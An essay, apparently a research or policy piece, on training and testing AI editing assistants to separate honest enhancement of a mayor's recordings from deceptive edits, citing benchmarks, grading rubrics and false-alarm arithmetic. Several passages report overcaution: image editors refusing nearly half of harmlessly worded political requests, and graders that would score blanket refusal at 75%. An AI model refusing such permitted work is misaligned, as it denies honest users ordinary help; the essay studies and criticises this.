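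The assistant's answer should change if the press officer writes "make the mayor look recovered" and mentions a hospital stay. The edit might be identical, but the officer has now said that it is meant to make residents believe something about the mayor's health. Askell and colleagues let context count against a request as well as in its favour, so the assistant should decline here. It could offer to help with an honest statement about the mayor's return to work.

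The dub is the hardest case to judge. The best default is to build the notice into the dub and explain why, because Adams's calls misled some listeners. An office could object that the mayor agreed, that the translation is accurate and that neither YouTube nor the American consultants' framework seems to require a notice. If the assistant insists on one, the office may just use a different tool. So if the office wants the notice removed from a video about recycling dates, the assistant can reasonably comply, suggest a caption and mention any law that requires a label. It should still insist on the notice in automated calls to voters, where a caption is impossible and Anthropic's policy rules out hiding the artificial voice.

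The dub is also the request where the asker's identity matters most. A good Spanish dub made for the mayor's office helps residents, but the same dub made for a stranger copies the mayor's voice without permission, so a consent check is worthwhile. The assistant should decline to rewrite the pledge even for the mayor. Removing the hum is harmless whoever asks, so a consent check there would only get in the way.

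A generic label would not resolve the problems behind the refusals in the last two rows, though supporters of disclosure might object that a labelled pledge hides nothing. The label would not identify the changed word, and a labelled crowd could still sway viewers. The office also has honest ways to get what it wants. If the mayor is now ready to promise 500 homes, the office can say so in a caption: "Since Tuesday, the mayor has committed to building all 500." That makes the promise just as binding without altering Tuesday's words. The office can also crop the image more closely to hide the empty seats without adding people. Viewers won't learn how many came, but they will see nothing false.

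The office might also have a harmless use for the bigger crowd, such as a mock-up to check whether the hall can seat 400. The assistant could make that picture with "Illustration" written across the middle. The label wouldn't interfere with planning the seating, but it would make the picture hard to pass off as a photograph of the meeting.

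## How a model could be trained and tested to recognise the line

To choose well between making an edit, suggesting a notice and declining, a model has to work out what the edit would lead viewers to believe. For the mayor's missing pause, the model first compares the original recording with the edited one and describes the change as the removal of four seconds of silence just before "500 homes". It then infers what residents would newly believe, probably that the mayor stated the number without hesitating. Finally, it judges whether that belief is false and important, and picks a response.

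Testing the steps separately makes mistakes easier to diagnose. A model that returns the edited speech without comment may have failed to detect the cut, or it may have detected the cut but classified it as trivial. These faults need different training. Testers can tell them apart by giving the model a correct description of the change and testing only what it does next.

Researchers were working on parts of this judgement before today's assistants existed. When DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced its Semantic Forensics programme, it argued that statistical methods alone could not keep up with manipulated media. It wanted software that looks for errors of meaning and reasons about whether somebody made the media for a malicious purpose. DARPA's *SemaFor* page gives mismatched earrings on a generated face as an example of such an error. The programme's later open competition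 has entrants separate fully synthetic images from authentic ones. It counts photographs edited without AI as authentic, which would include one where somebody enlarged a crowd by hand.

*Edited Media Understanding Frames* (2021) came closer to the mayor's case. A model received a picture before and after an edit and answered questions about why someone might make the edit and how it could mislead people. Human raters judged 48.2% of its answers accurate. The pictures came from online Photoshop contests, whose entries resemble deepfakes more than enhanced holiday photographs do, according to an earlier version of the work, *Edited Media Understanding* (Da, Forbes and colleagues, 2020). The dataset therefore largely left out the kind of edit that press offices ask for.

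### Comparing the recordings and describing the change

Ordinary software can do some of the comparison. If two videos line up, subtracting one from the other shows where the pixels differ, and comparing transcripts shows which words were removed. But saving a video again changes nearly every pixel slightly, and one cut misaligns all the later frames, so the model still has to pick out the differences that matter.

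*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images. Each question offered one true difference, two false ones and the option that nothing had changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Smoothing and other texture changes | Things added or removed | Changed text | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
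| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 75.1 | 92.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.1 | 79.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3 | 68.7 | 90.0 | 67.3 |

Most of the texture questions showed a face before and after software had smoothed it, which is similar to the edit the mayor's office wants. Three of these models usually noticed the smoothing, but Grok 4.3 mostly did not. The best models found added and removed objects harder to spot, and even the 79.6% overstates their ability, because a simple program that never saw the pictures got 61.2% of those questions right from the capital letters and punctuation in the answers.

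Every pair also contained a real change, so the test can't measure how often a model would report a difference between identical pictures. That rate matters because a press officer who reads two or three false reports will stop reading the model's reports.

Describing a change without a list of options is harder. In *EditInspector* (2025), models listed on average between 1 and 3.1 differences per edited picture, while people found six. The models did worst when the edit had removed something. Newer models would probably do better, but missing a removal could be serious if the edit took a protester's sign out of the hall.

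Developers can produce training data for this step cheaply, because whoever makes an edit knows what changed. *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) turned part of an existing collection of edited images into 301,142 training examples. But it shrank the images to about 384 pixels on each side to save memory. In a wide shot of the hall, the mayor's face might then be 30 pixels across, too small to show whether anyone had smoothed the skin.

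Video adds the problem of length. *M³-Verse* (2025) compared paired videos of the same scenes and found that the part of a model that processes images detects changes, but the model loses track of them over long footage. *VEBench* (2026) reports that models are poor at recognising both common types of cut and invisible cuts, which hide the join. An assistant that makes the cuts itself can keep a log of every cut, which will be more reliable than finding them by watching the video.

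The assistant also has to make the right cuts. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoughCut-Bench*, had eight models clean up 84 transcripts of people talking to camera and compared the results with professional editors' choices. GPT-5.5 removed 91% of the fillers, such as "uh", but its precision was only 40%, so many of its deletions were words the editors had kept. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because it counts each wrongly deleted word separately but counts a filler of several words as one item. The more cautious Seed-2.0-Lite removed 65% of the fillers with a precision of 69%. The cautious model is the better choice for a politician's speech, because deleting an "I think" might do harm, unlike leaving in an "um".

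Corrections were harder still. When speakers restarted a phrase, the best model removed the false start and kept the correction only 54% of the time. If the mayor said "400, sorry, 500 homes", a failing model might keep both numbers or only the wrong one. The models worked from text, so the test did not measure how well they judge a silence or a tone of voice.

### From the change to a false belief

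A model that correctly describes an edit, such as "the edit steadied the mayor's right hand", must still infer that residents may think the mayor is well. *Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) uses an automatic method to find the parts of a picture that matter most to its meaning. Software covers one region at a time, a second model captions what remains, and the regions whose loss changes the caption most count as decisive. This method would probably pick out the crowd and miss the hand, because captions rarely mention a tremor, even though a resident worried about the mayor's health might look mainly at the hand.

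*Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the whole inference. The researchers made 12,000 pairs of news pictures and captions, some faithful to a trustworthy article and some altered to mislead, and gave 14 models each pair together with the article. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the pictures, recognising 74% of the grossly misleading ones but only 53% of the subtly misleading ones. It also wrongly flagged about 20% of the faithful ones. It did better with misleading captions, recognising 93% of the gross cases and 72% of the subtle ones.

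With differently worded instructions, the same model's false alarms on pictures fell from about 20% to 14%, but it also missed more of the subtly misleading ones, recognising only 44%. These models are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better. The scores are also hard to apply to the mayor's video, because an image generator made the altered pictures from scratch and the team left out stories about identifiable public figures.

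*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on searching the web for the original footage behind misleading videos and explaining what was false. GPT-5.5, the best of them, explained every false point in 43% of the 222 videos. Three researchers with editing experience managed 37% on a smaller set. GPT-5.5 fully explained 60% of the videos in which an editor had left out a crucial part of one recording, but no more than 8% of those in any category that used AI-generated faces, objects or scenes.

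These scores are low partly because Yu and colleagues kept only clips that had fooled two leading models on sight. An assistant that has the mayor's original file faces an easier task. But models often focused on details such as subtitles and logos and missed changes in the story's emotional direction. That error would matter even with the original, because cutting a pause is such a change.

The least settled part of the judgement is whether a false belief is important, because people disagree about it. In *T-IMPACT*, Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026) asked three people to rate how much edits to 500 news posts changed what readers would take from them. In one of the paper's examples, adding glasses to a construction worker is a minor change and removing the worker is a major one. The raters gave exactly the same grade only 17% of the time. The correlation between one rater's scores and the average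 of the other two was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Singh and colleagues also built an automatic severity score for nearly 100,000 posts and tested mostly small, open models against it. The three models that answered written prompts had correlations with the score of between 0.01 and 0.12. But the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, so a model that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. Developers need better evidence of which edits people consider important before they can train a model to recognise them.

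### How editing systems choose a response now

A model that interpreted an edit perfectly could still respond badly, and deployed image editors seem to rely heavily on the wording of the request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 660 pictures with nine instructions: three neutral ones, such as a request to improve the picture's quality, three requests to hide sensitive details, and three requests for something harmful. A Gemini model refused 87% of the harmful instructions and a GPT model refused 82%, almost regardless of the picture. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, they refused only 24% and 22% of requests.

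The GPT model refused one harmful instruction every time but accepted another in a third of cases, although an automatic filter gave both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to keywords, such as "inappropriate". The mayor's office would not use such words. "Make the hall look full" sounds like a request for better lighting, so a system that judges requests by their wording would probably let it through.

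These models were older and smaller than the best now available, and the test covered violence, hate and similar risks more than deception. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the system accepted each request, so an accepted edit may still have produced a harmless picture.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Developers can teach a model to look past the wording of a request by training it on pairs of requests that are identical except for one fact. In a partial precedent, *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) trained models on pictures that differed by one small but meaningful edit, to make them more sensitive to detail. For enhancement requests, developers would usually keep the edit the same and change the circumstances. The pairs below are invented.

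| Edit | First case | Second case | Should the response differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a four-second pause | A campaign clip set to music | An interview about whether the mayor is medically fit to return to work | Yes: keep the pause in the interview |
| Steady a shaking hand | The hall was freezing | The hand shakes at every appearance | Yes: leave the lasting tremor in |
| Dub into Spanish in the mayor's voice | The mayor speaks fluent Spanish | The mayor speaks none | Yes: the second needs a notice about the language |
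| Enlarge the crowd | A seating plan marked "Illustration" | A post captioned "Tuesday's meeting" | Yes: decline the second |
| Cut the pause from the medical interview | The mayor is a Democrat | The mayor is a Republican | No |
| Remove a hum | The speaker is a mayor | The speaker is a music teacher | No |

In the first pair, the same four seconds of silence mean different things to viewers. Few people watch a campaign clip to see how quickly the candidate answers, but viewers of the interview are listening to judge whether the mayor can follow a question and find words. A model that treats both cases alike has learned a rule about pauses but not how viewers use them.

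The last two pairs check for the opposite mistake. They change a fact that should not affect the response, so any difference in the model's answers is a fault. Without such pairs, a model could do well on the rest of the table by treating every added detail as a reason for caution.

### Who should label the examples

Labelling every step well takes more than one group. The video editors who make the training clips can record exactly what they changed. Interpreters can check a dub, and people who were in the room can say whether the mayor looked exhausted.

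An experiment is the best way to establish what new beliefs an edit would give viewers. Researchers can show the original to one group and the edited version to another, then ask both groups how sure the mayor sounded or whether the mayor speaks Spanish. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the edit. This costs more than asking a few raters to guess what other people would think, but low agreement of the kind Singh and colleagues found suggests such guesses are unreliable.

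Voters from different parties should judge whether the new belief an edit creates is important, and people who stutter or use assistive voices should help judge edits to speech. Developers should not settle these questions alone, because they have a commercial interest in pleasing customers and avoiding scandals. Campaign consultants know campaign media well but have an interest in lenient labels.

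The usual ways of handling disagreement between annotators don't suit this task. Zhao and colleagues had a second professional review every transcript and discuss any differences with the first, then dropped cases that stayed ambiguous. That works for finding fillers, but here it would remove cases like the telling pause and leave mostly clear cases such as the hum and the invented crowd. Da and colleagues took the majority view of three workers, which makes a narrow split look like agreement. It would be better to record how opinion divides. If 60% of viewers think a pause matters, the model can learn to tell the press officer that many viewers may mind losing it, without declaring the cut deceptive.

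When raters disagree along party lines, researchers also need to check whether they are judging the edit or the politician. Researchers can invent a mayor, show every rater the same edit, and tell half of them that the mayor is a Democrat and half that the mayor is a Republican. If each party's raters object only when the mayor is from the other party, they are probably judging the politician, and developers should not train on those objections. Objections that raters raise whichever party the mayor is assigned are better evidence about the edit.

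Labels from different countries may differ for good reasons, so they should not be averaged. Indian viewers know that Narendra Modi speaks Hindi, so they need less warning about a Tamil dub than a newcomer to the mayor's town needs about a Spanish one. Laws also differ between countries. Raters in each country should therefore label edits for an audience they know, and the model's output should depend on the intended audience. If the audience is unclear, the model can prompt the user for it or suggest a notice that would do no harm anywhere.

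### Principles, graded examples and reinforcement learning

Written principles, such as those in Claude's constitution, give a model general rules to apply to edits its trainers never thought of. One such rule might be to compare what viewers would conclude from the edited version with what people in the room saw and heard. In a common training method, the model drafts a response, criticises it using the principles and rewrites it, and the developer then trains the model on the improved version. But a principle doesn't specify how much weight to give a four-second pause when a press officer wants a shorter video.

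Graded examples help with that. For the medical interview, a trainer could write four responses and rank them. The worst cuts the pause without mentioning it. Refusing to edit the video is a little better, and making all the cuts but listing them is better again. The best response removes the hum and the "um"s, keeps the pause and explains why in a sentence. Training on such rankings makes the model more likely to produce the preferred responses, including for similar requests. Some evidence suggests that this general kind of training transfers, since models that Wu and colleagues trained on their invented news stories improved on three other misinformation tests.

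In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits assistants that use editing tools, because the grader can score what the model did as well as what it told the user. *RUBAS* (2026) splits the score for such a system into four parts, each made up of yes-or-no criteria. Applied to the interview, they might look like this:

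- Choice of tool: did the model use a simple cutting tool, which cannot invent speech?
- Tool settings: did the settings leave the four-second pause alone?
- Final response: did the model tell the user what it had cut and what it had kept?
- Helpfulness: did the user get a video without the hum and the "um"s?

If the four grading criteria had equal weight and a refusal automatically passed the first three, a model that refused every request would score 75%, while one that tried to help but chose the wrong settings and described them badly would score 50%. Training on these scores would teach a model to refuse when unsure. Developers can prevent this by giving helpfulness more weight or by failing unnecessary refusals on the other criteria too.

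The grader, which is often a model, also needs to know what was changed. *VETO* (2026), for example, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash the original picture, the edited one and the instruction, and has it judge whether the edit followed the instruction and kept the person recognisable. A grader that overlooks smoothed skin would give full marks to a response that doesn't mention the smoothing. Developers can avoid this by giving the grader the editors' log of the changes.

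### Why false alarms favour a question or a label

Even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag honest requests if deceptive ones are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests to enhance recordings of public figures, and 2% of them, or 200, are deceptive. If the model catches 90% of the deceptive requests, it flags 180 and misses 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest requests, that adds another 490. Of the 670 requests flagged, only 180, or 27%, are deceptive.

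A 5% false-alarm rate is not a pessimistic assumption. When Yu and colleagues showed models 60 authentic videos, two Claude models each wrongly flagged three (5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged ten (16.7%). The sample was small and the task was different, so these figures give only a rough idea of the range. The table shows the effect of changing only the false-alarm rate.

| Honest requests wrongly flagged | Number | Deceptive requests flagged | Share of flags that are deceptive |
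|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 180 | 79% |
| 5% | 490 | 180 | 27% |
| 16.7% | 1,637 | 180 | 10% |

If the assistant refuses everything it flags in the 5% case, it turns away 490 honest users. It will also prevent fewer than 180 deceptive edits, because some deceptive users will switch to another tool. If half of them switch, it prevents 90.

Suppose the assistant asks a short question or suggests a label instead. Assume that this causes an honest user a twentieth as much trouble as a refusal, and that it prevents or corrects only one in five of the flagged deceptive edits. Honest users then face as much trouble in total as about 25 refusals would cause, and the assistant prevents or corrects 36 deceptive edits. Refusing would stop 54 more, but the added trouble for honest users would equal that of about 465 refusals. So refusal is the better policy only if preventing one deceptive edit justifies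 wrongly refusing about nine honest people.

Smoothing skin or shortening a pause plainly isn't deceptive, while fabricating a candidate's withdrawal from the race on the night before an election probably is. Some warning signs are also more certain than others. Painting 300 people into a picture captioned "Tuesday's meeting" would create a false record, so the assistant can decline that request without guessing at anyone's motives. It should keep questions and labels for the more numerous requests where it can't tell whether the edit is deceptive.

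### What training cannot fix

A model can compare an edited recording with the original only if it has the original. If a mayor's office uploads a video that somebody has already cut, the assistant will take that version as its starting point. Searching the web would not help if the original exists only on a colleague's phone. Yu and colleagues used videos whose sources were publicly available online, and even then the best search found the source only 60% of the time.

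The assistant also can't control what happens to the file afterwards. A close-up of the mayor is honest under the caption "The mayor speaks about housing" and misleading under "A packed hall". The user may not know which caption the office will choose, or may lie about it. A test can measure whether the model responds sensibly to what the user tells it, but can't establish that the user is telling the truth.

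Users can also divide an edit into harmless-looking parts. They might ask the model to remove the "um"s, then shorten the silences, then smooth the joins. If the model compares each version only with the one before it, it may never detect that the speaker now sounds like a different person. Comparing every version with the first upload would solve this within one conversation, and developers should include such sequences of requests in their tests. This comparison would not help if the user opened a second account or finished the job in another program.

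A video may lose its label, so training should not reward the model for adding one as though every viewer will see it. A grader could score the video twice, once with the label and once without, and accept the label as a solution only if losing it would do little harm.

The last danger is that a model learns to treat any politician's face as a sign of deception, because doing so will improve its score if most of the politicians in its training data are trying to deceive someone. Something similar may already affect image editors. Yang and colleagues took the pictures with the highest risk scores from a "political" category that included politicians, ballot boxes and protests. Of the 270 requests involving these pictures, 180 had harmless wording. The Gemini model accepted only 94 requests in total, so it must have blocked at least 86 of the harmlessly worded ones, or nearly half. The GPT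 model accepted 190 of the 270.

Refusing harmless edits because they involve a politician denies ordinary help to honest politicians and their staff. Training data should include many requests from politicians who only want a hum removed from a recording, and many deceptive requests from people who have never run for office. Developers should also publish false-alarm rates separately for each party and country, because an average of 5% could hide a rate of 2% for one party and 8% for its rival.
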